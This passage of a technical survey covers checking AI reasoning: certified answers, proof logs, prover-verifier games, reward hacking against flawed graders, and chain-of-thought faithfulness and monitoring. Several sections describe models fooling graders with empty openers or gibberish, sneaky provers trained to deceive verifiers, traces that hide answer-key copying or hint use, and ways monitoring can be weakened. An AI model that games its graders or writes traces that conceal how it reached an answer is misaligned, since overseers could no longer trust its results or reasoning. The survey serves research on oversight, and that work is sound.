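A user could spend the same computing budget on asking the model several times and accepting an answer only if all the attempts agree. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, made this comparison on 100 graduate-level science questions, using smaller models with openly available weights. The solver's first answer was right 56.3% of the time. They ran Theoria three times on each question and compared it with eight unanimous samples from the solver:

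| | Theoria | Eight unanimous samples |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts answered | 35% | 35% |
| Accuracy of those answers | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| Output tokens per question | 44,761 | About 42,300 |
| Input tokens per question | 71,628 | About 6,400 |
| Output tokens per accepted answer | About 128,000 | About 121,000 |
| Input tokens per accepted answer | About 205,000 | About 18,000 |

The cost per accepted answer is almost three times the cost per question because both methods decline to answer 65% of the questions. Theoria's accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher, but the 95% interval for this difference runs from −8.2 to 18.5, so the experiment does not show which method is more accurate. Nineteen samples together used about as many tokens as Theoria. If attempts that produced no answer are ignored, the samples all agreed on 47% of the questions, and 85.1% of those agreed answers were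 correct.

Unlike agreement among samples, Theoria also provides a written argument that a person can inspect. Gupta and colleagues asked other AI models to review the 105 certified arguments. The models accepted only 61% to 68% of them, depending on how the reviews were combined. In 25 cases, the answer was correct but the main reviewer rejected the reasoning. The reviewers saw a shortened version of each argument and may themselves have been wrong, so this does not prove that a third of the arguments are invalid. Still, the results show that a correct answer is weak evidence that the accompanying reasoning is valid.

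Theoria's certified answers were correct less often when they relied on a convention it had added (40 of 51) than when they did not (52 of 54). One such convention narrowed a general question to quantum field theories. An added convention resembles a trusted step in an SMT proof, so users should see it listed beside the answer.

A refusal can be equally hard to interpret. In a separate test with a weaker configuration, 88 of 100 questions ran to completion, but 52 of these never reached a judge because the model could not write its argument in the required format. Theoria recorded them as declined, although no judge had found fault with the reasoning. Format problems also limit which subjects Theoria can cover. With stronger models, Saldivar and Slivinski found that it certified all seven general physics questions in one test but only 7 of 22 in organic chemistry.

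### Explanations in constraint programming

Solver developers have also worked with written reasons that a simple program could not check. In constraint programming, a user can state a rule such as "these variables all take different values" without translating it into clauses. The solver repeatedly removes values that the rules exclude, and some solvers record an explanation for each removal, such as "if x is 1, then y is not 1".

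Bjørner and colleagues call proofs built from such explanations unsatisfactory, because they rely on the written reasons being correct. A single explanation can depend on complicated reasoning about a whole schedule or route, which a simple checker can't verify efficiently. In *An Auditable Constraint Programming Solver*, Gocht, McCreesh and Nordström (2022) ask why anyone should trust a checker complicated enough to understand every type of rule. They also report that at least 45 of about 3,500 claimed solutions in a 2021 solver competition were wrong, so some check is needed.

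Flippo, Sidorov and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-Stage Proof Logging Framework to Certify the Correctness of CP Solvers*, print an example that shows how easily a wrong reason can pass unnoticed. The task is to place three queens on a three-by-three chessboard so that none attacks another. The variables q1, q2 and q3 give the column of the queen in each row, and three rules apply:

- **c1:** q1, q2 and q3 are all different.
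- **c2:** q1 + 1, q2 + 2 and q3 + 3 are all different.
- **c3:** q1 − 1, q2 − 2 and q3 − 3 are all different.

The printed proof gives c2 as the reason for the step "if q1 = 1, then q2 is not 2". But c2 only requires the two sums to differ, and here they are 2 and 4, so it allows this placement. The rule that forbids it is c3, because both differences are 0. The step is true, but its stated reason is wrong. A reader who knows that the two queens share a diagonal could easily miss the error. It does not affect the paper's software, which has the checker VeriPB verify the final proof.

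Gocht and colleagues translated a problem's constraints into 0-1 inequalities and derived every explanation from them with VeriPB's few simple rules. The checker therefore needs no built-in rules for queens or timetables. Users no longer have to trust the explanations, though they still have to trust the translation. Flippo and colleagues reduced the overhead by having the solver log only the clauses it learns. A separate program then discards the unnecessary clauses and fills in the missing steps. Logging often adds less than 10% to the solving time.

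A citation in Theoria resembles the older explanations because it gives a reason that a model must then judge to be good enough or not. VeryTrace's calculations are closer to the newer approach because a program can repeat them. But nobody has a small set of rules from which a program could derive most statements in ordinary language, so the solver developers' remedy is not yet available for those statements.

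### Judges that share the same mistakes

Gupta and colleagues, writing with Saldivar and Slivinski, state that Theoria certifies answers "without a formal-kernel soundness guarantee". A certificate means that the judges and filters accepted an argument, but they could all be wrong. Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same error only 1% of the time, but if they have the same blind spots, the figure can be as high as 10%. Saldivar and Slivinski acknowledge that judges trained on the same data may share a misconception about a theorem.

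Judges can also agree simply because they accept almost everything. Gupta and colleagues had pairs of openly available models review the same 105 certified arguments. The models accepted about 89% to 94% of them, but their verdicts matched barely more often than expected by chance. Agreement statistics can look poor when nearly all verdicts are the same, so this result does not measure the models' accuracy. Still, a second approval from such a model may add little information.

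Some errors are hard to catch no matter how many judges check the steps. If the starting list has "at least" where the problem has "at most", every later step can be valid and the answer still wrong. Theoria has a separate judge for the starting list, but Saldivar and Slivinski note that subtle misreadings can get past it. The meaning of a word can also shift gradually over several steps, each of which looks acceptable. These are specification gaps like those in Lean, except that in Lean a statement's meaning is fixed once it is written down.

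Someone who knows what "certified" means for a SAT proof may mistake a certificate from ProofSketch or Theoria for the same kind of guarantee. A more useful report would list which steps a program checked, which steps a model judged, and which objections the system overruled. A person could then concentrate on the steps that depend on judgment.

No test of Theoria involved a model that had learned to get past its judges. Lean's developers could fix the kernel bugs that let false proofs through, but a persuasive false argument may exploit a weakness in a model judge that nobody knows how to remove.

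## Training models to write solutions that a weaker verifier can check

A model has more trouble judging another model's solutions when that other model has been trained against it. In a prover-verifier game, researchers train one model, the prover, to write solutions that a weaker model, the verifier, will accept. They also train the verifier to reject convincing solutions with wrong answers. The goal is a prover whose solutions are legible, meaning easy for a less capable model or a person to check.

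The idea comes from interactive proofs, a 1980s theory of how a powerful prover can convince a limited verifier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the verifier in this theory is an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. In the newer games, the verifier is usually a neural network trained on examples.

### Completeness and soundness

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, define what the training should achieve. Let π(x) be the prover's solution to a problem x, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's score for a solution z, from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept). A solution counts as correct if its final answer is right. The prover is checkable if some verifier meets two conditions:

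- **Completeness:** for every problem x, if π(x) is correct, then v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- **Soundness:** for every problem x and every possible solution z′, if z′ is incorrect, then v(x, z′) = 0.

A SAT proof checker has properties with the same names, but it accepts a log because each step is valid. Kim and Lee's conditions concern only the final answer, so a verifier that could solve every problem itself would meet both by comparing answers, without reading the steps. The game therefore needs a verifier too weak to find the solutions alone. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) assume such a verifier in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, which reports the OpenAI experiment that Kim and Lee build on.

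Both papers prove a theorem that links the game to such conditions. If the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover then gives its best response, the conditions hold exactly when neither side can gain by changing its strategy. But Kirchner and colleagues point out that training real neural networks is not guaranteed to reach this state. They aim for a verifier that accepts most correct solutions and resists a limited set of attacks.

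### One round of training

In OpenAI's version, a single prover model plays two roles, which its prompt assigns at random. In the helpful role it should write correct, convincing solutions, and in the sneaky role it should write incorrect, convincing ones. A round has two phases:

1. **Verifier training.** The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
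2. **Prover training.** The prover writes batches of solutions in each role. A reward based on the verifier's score and the known answer makes some kinds of solution more likely and others less likely.

The reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average of its batch. If the score is no better than average, the reward is −1, whatever the answer. If the score is above average, the reward is the amount by which it exceeds the average when the answer suits the role, and the negative of that amount when it does not.

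One of Kim and Lee's problems can serve as an example. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, so the total is 42 + 126 = 168. Suppose the verifier gives four solutions the scores 4, 3, 0 and −3, which average 1:

| Final answer | Score | Score minus average | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 168 (right) | 4 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| 126 (wrong) | 3 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
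| 168 (right) | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 210 (wrong) | −3 | −4 | −1 | −1 |

The third solution is right but unconvincing, so the helpful prover loses reward for it, which pushes it to write more legibly. The sneaky prover learns to produce solutions like the second, and these become training examples for the next verifier. Both models then return to their starting state, so only the verifier's collection of examples changes from round to round.

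### OpenAI's experiment with grade-school mathematics

Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family and measured their relative size by the amount of computation used to pretrain them. The game worked similarly with verifiers from about 1/1,000 to 1/60 of the prover's size. At 1/10,000, training became unstable and produced weak provers. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, possibly because a sneaky prover of the same size could predict its mistakes.

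For comparison, they also trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, became slower and less accurate as this training went on, especially on problems that the model could not solve reliably.

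The game had the opposite effect. The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, these solutions were as legible as those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and more of them were correct. The contractors also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions, which suggests that solutions that fool a small verifier can also fool people in a hurry. The sneaky prover result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed.

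The verifiers also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers to attack them, with up to 8,000 training steps per attack. After the first round, no attack succeeded against verifiers 1/100 the prover's size, but verifiers 1/1,000 its size remained vulnerable until the fifth and last round.

Making solutions more legible reduced accuracy, a loss called the legibility tax. Kim and Lee put the accuracy of OpenAI's legible prover at 60%, compared with 80% for the prover trained only for correctness.

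### The legibility tax and the cost of a proof log

Proof logging also has a downside, mainly that it slows the solver. For RoundingSat, the median increase in solving time was 2.7%, and the answers stayed the same. A solver that has to switch off a technique it cannot log, as Lingeling did in 2013, may fail to solve some problems, in which case it reports no answer. Under the legibility tax, by contrast, a prover gives wrong answers to problems it could have solved.

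The difference arises because a solver prints its steps as it searches, whereas OpenAI's prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text. Training that changed the explanation could therefore also change the answer.

Reasoning models trained without such a game show a weaker form of the same tension. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 models. They gave the beginnings of these traces to weaker models and measured how often those models reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write somewhat less useful traces (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but ranked eleventh in usefulness.

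The correlation is imperfect, since Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third in accuracy but first in usefulness. The test also used only traces with correct answers, so it measures whether a weak model can continue good reasoning, which is easier than finding an error in bad reasoning.

### A separate model that rewrites the solution

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that the tax might shrink if one model found the answer and another wrote the explanation. Kim and Lee do this in what they call a decoupled game. They train a solver only for correctness, then leave it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's working for the verifier.

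The translator has two roles. In the faithful role, it must keep the solver's answer, even if the answer is wrong. In the sneaky role, it receives the right answer and must argue for a different one. The verifier learns from both, as in the original game.

The solver and translator both started from Llama-2-7b-chat, and the verifier from the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. Kim and Lee used 16,000 grade-school problems from a dataset called GSM8K-Aug, half for the verifier and half for the other two models. After eight rounds, they tested accuracy on 1,024 new problems:

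| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained as in OpenAI's game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases, so the tax almost disappeared. The 22.3% probably overstates the tax in the original game. Kim and Lee's version differed from OpenAI's in its models and several training details, and they note that the single prover had no space to reason before writing its explanation. That could account for part of its low accuracy.

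The evidence that the solutions became easier to check is much weaker. Kim and Lee did not test the solutions on people, but they report that the sneaky translator needed more training steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and that the faithful translator's solutions generally became shorter and more structured.

Their library example shows why a shorter solution is not always easier to check. In the last round, the faithful translator's solution calculates that 42 books went out yesterday and 126 today, then gives the answer 168 without showing the addition, although its prompt asks for every step in detail. The sneaky translator's solution has the same two calculations but gives the answer 126. Most readers can supply the missing addition, but that step separates the right answer from the wrong one. On harder problems, such a gap could be difficult to fill.

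### How far the translator resembles an elaborator

Like the untrusted elaborators for DRAT proofs, the translator prepares another program's result for the final check. If that check is sound, nobody has to trust either program.

A translator can write an explanation for any answer, even a wrong one, whereas no elaborator can turn a false claim of unsatisfiability into a valid LRAT proof, because none exists. Since 56.9% of the final answers in Kim and Lee's test were right, about 43% of the translations argued for a wrong one. During training, the faithful translator gets a lower reward for a more convincing text when the solver is wrong, but once it is in use, it gets no labels showing which answers are wrong, so only the verifier can protect the user from them.

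Unlike the Coq checker for SAT proofs, the verifier has no proof of soundness. Kim and Lee's theorem describes a verifier at equilibrium, which their training only approximates. Kirchner and colleagues define soundness only against provers from the same family as the helpful one, so a verifier that resists those provers may still fail against a stronger model or a new style of argument.

One way to restore the guarantee is to train only the prover. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes earlier work on "self-proving models", in which a trained model must convince a fixed verifier specified by hand. Soundness then holds against every prover, and only the model's success rate depends on the training. This works only for questions that a fixed program can check, a limit that also applies to SAT and Lean. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) instead studies in theory how to learn a verifier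 for individual reasoning steps, with guarantees that hold even if an adversary writes the steps.

### What happens when models train against faulty graders

Many developers now train models by reinforcement learning with an automatic grader. The model writes several answers to a question, and training makes the answers that the grader accepts more likely, including any wrong ones. This resembles the search pressure on Lean's kernel, except that training also makes the model more likely to reuse a trick that worked.

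*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in which a model stopped solving problems and wrote only short openers such as "Thought process:". The grader, a language model with 72 billion parameters, accepted these as correct even though it had the reference answer. Other graders, including leading commercial models of the time, had the same flaw.

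A more accurate grader can be easier to exploit. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, fine-tuned a small grader for mathematics. On a fixed set of answers, the share of correct answers it recognized rose from 49% to 62%, and the answers it accepted were more often correct. But when they trained a model against this grader, the rewards rose sharply after about 450 steps while the quality of the answers, as judged by GPT-4o, fell. The model had learned to earn rewards by writing a single symbol or long strings of gibberish. This did not happen with the original grader in their tests.

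Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) explain in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that a flaw in the grader affects training only if the model produces answers that trigger it. They define a pattern's exposure as how often the model writes it multiplied by how often the grader wrongly accepts it. If a model writes 256 answers per training step, a pattern that makes up 2% of them and passes 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. One that makes up 0.5% and passes 90% of the time earns about one. The model will probably exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the grader is better at rejecting it.

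In Lyu and colleagues' main experiments, models exploited the grader in 12 of 36 runs. The first pattern they exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. The researchers had planted the patterns in the model beforehand because it almost never produced them naturally. We can therefore use the results to predict which flaw a model will exploit first, but not how often models will exploit graders in ordinary training.

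The model exploited the grader only on hard problems. The training method compares each answer with others to the same question, so an accepted answer counts for more when few others are accepted. In a group of eight, its weight is √(7(1 − q)/(8q)), where q is the share of the group that the grader accepts. The weight is about 2.5 if only one answer is accepted and about 0.5 if six are. When the model can't solve a problem, few other answers pass, so a trick that does pass gets a large boost. Hard problems are also the ones users would most like an automatic grader to help with.

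The damage is usually difficult to measure because nobody has a perfect grader for comparison. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task that can be graded perfectly. A model had to explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked an action by citing the relevant features of the request, and a program could compute exactly which features mattered.

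They then trained the model with a flawed grader that checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. This grader did not penalize irrelevant features, so the model learned to cite more of them. One explanation late in training cited eight features when three would have been enough. The flawed grader's score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. When the model was trained with the exact grader instead, the true score rose to 0.871 on average.

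The flawed grader was an ordinary program, so the problem is not limited to learned graders. A language model used as the grader did no harm in the same test. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with other settings, the flawed grader did harm every time, but the amount varied.

### Why imperfect graders can still work

Some researchers have found that training tolerates many grading errors. In one test, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026) trained a model to write short programs and randomly reversed all the test results for some groups of answers. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the final score stayed within one percentage point of the score without errors, though the uncertainty was larger than one point. If the chance of a reversal is p, the average learning signal shrinks to 1 − 2p of its original strength, so at 20%, 60% of the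 signal remains and still points in the right direction.

The model cannot exploit random reversals. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that the difference between random and exploitable errors explains most of the apparent disagreement. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false acceptances that the model can learn to trigger can halt progress or cause a collapse, sometimes even when rare at first. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted the results. The best score was 0.871 with a large grader and 0.704 with a small one, compared with 0.900 for real tests. These were single runs, so they do not show which kinds of error caused the lower scores.

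Developers can also repair a grader. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 empty openings, labeled as wrong, to their grader's training examples, and it then rejected nearly all the tricks they had found. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent benchmark in which a model learned to overwhelm a grader by inserting complicated code into its actions, until a style check was added. Huang and colleagues used a grader that gives its verdict directly, without writing out reasoning that a strange answer could derail, and its rewards stayed close to the true quality throughout training.

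Such repairs may work only against known tricks. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which retraining a grader prevented every collapse, but a new search still found inputs that fooled it 9% to 31% of the time.

The strongest evidence for learned verifiers comes from mathematics. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write proofs in ordinary language, using a verifier model's score as the reward. The verifier could earn full reward for giving a bad proof a low score even if it invented the flaws it listed. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second verifier to check whether the listed flaws were real.

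They also kept improving the verifier as the prover improved. For each new proof, they ran the verifier many times and used the second verifier to confirm any flaws it reported. They labeled a proof bad if it had confirmed flaws and good if no run found a real flaw. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labeling entirely.

For the hardest problems, the system generated and revised many proofs until one passed all 64 checks or it reached a limit. Human experts then graded the best proofs. They judged that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Because people did the final grading, these scores cannot be the result of errors that the verifier missed. They show that a prover can improve greatly when trained against a learned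 verifier that developers keep retraining.

Learned verifiers for advanced proofs still make mistakes. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) presents one that accepts a proof only if it passes all eight separate checks. It scored 82.1 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected proofs. It did much better than GPT-5.5 but is far less reliable than a proof checker. Few defenses against exploitable errors have been tested while a model was training against them. Gupta and Joshi found only seven such studies, each on one task or a few models.

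## Whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer

Even a perfect verifier of the kind these games aim for would only establish that an answer is right. But people who oversee AI models often read a reasoning trace to find out what the model was doing, such as whether it worked from the evidence it cites, copied the answer, or pursued a goal its users never gave it.

A solver's proof log doesn't have to show how the solver reached its answer. One can trim the log, reorder it or replace it with another solver's proof of the same formula without weakening the certificate. Making the same changes to a model's reasoning trace would destroy its value as a record of the model's behavior, even if every step in the replacement were correct.

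*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes faithful from unfaithful reasoning by how information gets from the prompt to the answer. In faithful reasoning, the information that determines the answer passes through the written trace. In unfaithful reasoning, that information can bypass the trace, which may look plausible without having produced the answer.

### A valid argument for a copied answer

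Suppose a model has to find a factor of 8,633 other than 1 and 8,633 itself. A file in its working folder contains the answer key, which gives 89. The model reads the file, answers 89 and writes this trace:

1. The square root of 8,633 is just under 93.
2. 93² is 8,649, which is 16 more than 8,633.
3. 16 is 4², so 8,633 = 93² − 4² = (93 − 4) × (93 + 4) = 89 × 97.

Every line of the trace is true, and a simple program could confirm the arithmetic, so a user needs nothing else to be sure of the answer. But the trace describes a search that never took place, so it would mislead anyone who wanted to know whether the model can factor numbers or whether it opens answer keys. An experimenter could expose this by changing the number in the answer key to 83, which is not a factor. If the model then answers 83, its answer came from the key.

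A trace can also be faithful but invalid. In the earlier shirt example, if the model actually added the two discounts, as it wrote, its trace accurately describes an incorrect calculation.

The outside influence may be subtler than a copied number. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* points out that hidden information can influence the many choices a model makes as it writes, while the text stays plausible. A model comparing two job applicants might list only true facts, but mostly ones that favor the applicant its user seems to prefer. A second model checking each step for logical errors would find none.

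### Experiments with planted hints

In the standard test of faithfulness, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, they assume that the hint influenced it and check whether the trace mentions that influence.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version of this test in 2025, using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The reasoning traces that omitted these hints tended to be longer than those that mentioned them, so brevity does not explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

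Young applied a similar design to 12 models with openly available weights. Each answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. In 10,276 cases, a hint given as text moved the model to the wrong option it pointed to. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, then decided whether the trace acknowledged the hint:

| What the hint told the model | Influenced answers | Acknowledged |
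|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favors this option | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unauthorized access to the answer key revealed this option | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The overall rate was 69.7%, but it ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently more faithful.

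These percentages depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's, where the hints were more explicit and the judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgment. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports 59%. When Young replaced the judge with a method that first searched for key phrases, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%. Comparisons within one test are more informative. In Chua and Evans's test, the DeepSeek model without reasoning training described the hint's influence only 7% of the time, compared with 59% for R1.

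Users who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rougher keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test is too strict because it confuses an incomplete account with an unfaithful one. Any short text must leave out most of what happens inside a model. In some models, other measures rated as faithful more than half of the traces that the hint test had flagged. Giving models more computation when they answer raised the share of traces that mentioned the hint to as much as 90% in some settings. The objection is convincing when the hint was one of several influences, but weaker when the trace gives a different origin for the answer, as the factoring trace does.

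Unfaithful traces also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for cases in which a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. If a model answers yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, something other than the stated facts is probably producing the answer.

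### Written reasoning as a source for monitoring

A model's written reasoning may help an overseer even if it is incomplete. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue that reasoning traces offer a useful but fragile way to supervise AI models. They propose that an automated monitor read the traces and flag signs of misbehavior. Models that exploit a flaw in their training task often write openly that they are doing so, with phrases such as "Let's hack". The group regards monitoring as an addition to other safety measures, because a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence that a model is safe.

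OpenAI's researchers aim for monitorability, which they define as how well a monitor can predict a particular feature of a model's behavior. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use an example to distinguish it from faithfulness. A model that skips "2 × 2 = 4" in a long multiplication has left out part of its computation, but a monitor that knows that fact can still follow the work.

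Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, use three kinds of test:

- **Intervention:** they change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that this affected the model.
- **Process:** they choose problems with only a few possible solution methods and ask whether the monitor can find one of them in the trace.
- **Outcome:** they use tasks in which the result reveals what the model did, such as a programming task whose tests no honest solution can pass.

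Their score multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 95% scores 0.76, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25. Longer traces were generally easier to monitor. Monitors that saw only the trace did much better than those that saw only the model's actions and final answers. A developer could often improve monitorability by switching to a smaller model that reasons for longer, though it would be slightly less capable and use more computation.

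Monitorability is hard to measure when the monitored behavior is rare. In one test, the prompt gave the model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose, and the monitor's score seemed to fall late in training. Guan and colleagues later found that the model had mostly stopped giving deliberately wrong answers. Many of the remaining wrong answers were ordinary mistakes, so their traces contained nothing for the monitor to detect. They now use some of the model's answers to select questions where the prompt has an effect, and compute the score from the remaining answers. After about 600 training steps, fewer than 10% of the questions qualified, which was too few to report a result.

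### Whether hard tasks force reasoning into the trace

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a trace may reveal what a model is doing. The first is that models tend to think out loud even when they don't need to, though this habit could disappear. The second is that on hard tasks they may have to. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which compute each token by passing information upward through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can return to the early layers only if the model writes a token and reads it back, so a long enough chain of dependent steps must pass through the written text.

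*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) puts a number on this argument by measuring depth, the length of the longest chain of simple operations that a model can carry out between readable tokens. Operations that can run at the same time count once, so adding four numbers has a depth of two, since one step adds two pairs and the next adds their sums. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the depth is at most 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. At the model's maximum text length, this bound is 11,662, and doubling the length adds 20.

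The figure is an upper limit on silent computation, and the model may do less. The limit still leaves room for a good deal of reasoning, and it applies only to this design. In a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one token to the next, the depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. A model with a lasting memory that people cannot read has no such limit.

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), the independent evaluator METR tested the argument. It gave three models mathematics questions that the models had failed in all ten attempts, along with clues to the answers. A correct answer therefore almost certainly meant that the model had used the clue. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complicated for the model to use without written reasoning. The trace plausibly omitted both the steps and any mention of the clue in only three of these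 runs.

This result relies on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7. The trace gives a false source but shows the calculation, so it counts as faithful. Under a strict definition that required the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with complicated clues. A monitor could still detect 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly clear 96.2% of those that did not. However, METR used an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, and that prompt may also have led them to mention the clues more often.

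Newer models show a similar pattern. Dhoot's *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026) tests 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 60 questions each. Simple hints stated the answer, while complex hints required a calculation, such as numbering the letters from A = 0 and finding the remainder when X + D is divided by 4. Since X is 23 and D is 3, the sum is 26 and the remainder is 2, which points to C. GPT-5.5 followed simple hints without mentioning them 38 percentage points more often than it chose the same option without a hint. With complex hints, this difference was at most about 5 points for any model.

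Dhoot also found that most of the models could multiply multi-digit numbers only by writing out the work, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could do it without writing. As models improve, fewer tasks may require them to write out their reasoning. When a model could work out a hint without writing, it still usually mentioned the hint, but training could change this. Redwood Research's *proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* therefore recommends that AI companies measure and report what their models can do without written reasoning.

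Some useful computation leaves no readable trace. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) had 13 models answer immediately after filler, a sequence of irrelevant words or numbers that was the same for every question. This raised accuracy on simple artificial tasks by up to 13 percentage points. The gain doesn't always come from hidden work on the question, since in one multiplication test it remained when the researchers prevented the model from reading the question while it processed the filler. Filler helped much less than ordinary written reasoning.

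*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, so a long trace does not prove that the model needed it. When a model does need its trace, the trace must contain information the model uses, but people may still be unable to understand it. Korbak and colleagues expect traces to be readable by default because models learn from human text, but they warn that much more reinforcement learning could weaken this tendency.

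### How training changes the trace

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the final answer and does not reward or penalize the reasoning trace. Guan and colleagues found that this did not materially reduce monitorability at the scale of current leading models, although other kinds of training can.

Training a model to write shorter reasoning saves money, but it can make the reasoning less complete and understandable. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B to write less and had a judge model rate how complete and understandable its traces were, on a scale from 0 to 4. On graduate-level science questions, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after 200 training steps.

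Rewarding traces for looking good is riskier, because a model can learn to leave out whatever the grader penalizes. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) recommends against strong training pressure on traces, since developers may not notice when the traces stop being informative. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, also advises developers not to train traces to "look nice", all else equal.

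Companies have accidentally broken this rule. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines a case in which OpenAI's graders had access to the reasoning traces. OpenAI's evidence rules out a huge, easily measured effect, but Redwood thinks the tests could have missed serious damage. Redwood describes similar accidents at Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. If such training makes traces misleading, researchers may misjudge how well-behaved the resulting models are.

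Anwar and colleagues show that training can also make traces more informative. Their method rewards a trace for making the model's own output more predictable. For each question, the model writes several traces and outputs. The reward for a trace z with output o is

log π(o | x, z) − log [the average of π(o | x, zₖ) over all the traces zₖ],

divided by the length of the output, where π is the probability that the model assigns and x is the question. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after three others. The average is 0.25, so its own trace makes the output 3.2 times as likely as average, and the reward is positive. If the output were equally likely after every trace, the reward would be zero. The method also penalizes changes in which outputs follow a given trace, which discourages the model from giving words private meanings.

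On the science questions, this recovered 56% of the monitorability lost through shortening and kept 80% of the reduction in length. In another test, Anwar and colleagues started with a model whose traces almost never revealed that its code cheated on the tests. A monitor's detection rate rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, with false alarms in 3.9% of honest cases. Training the model only to write traces of the same length gave a detection rate of 3.9%.

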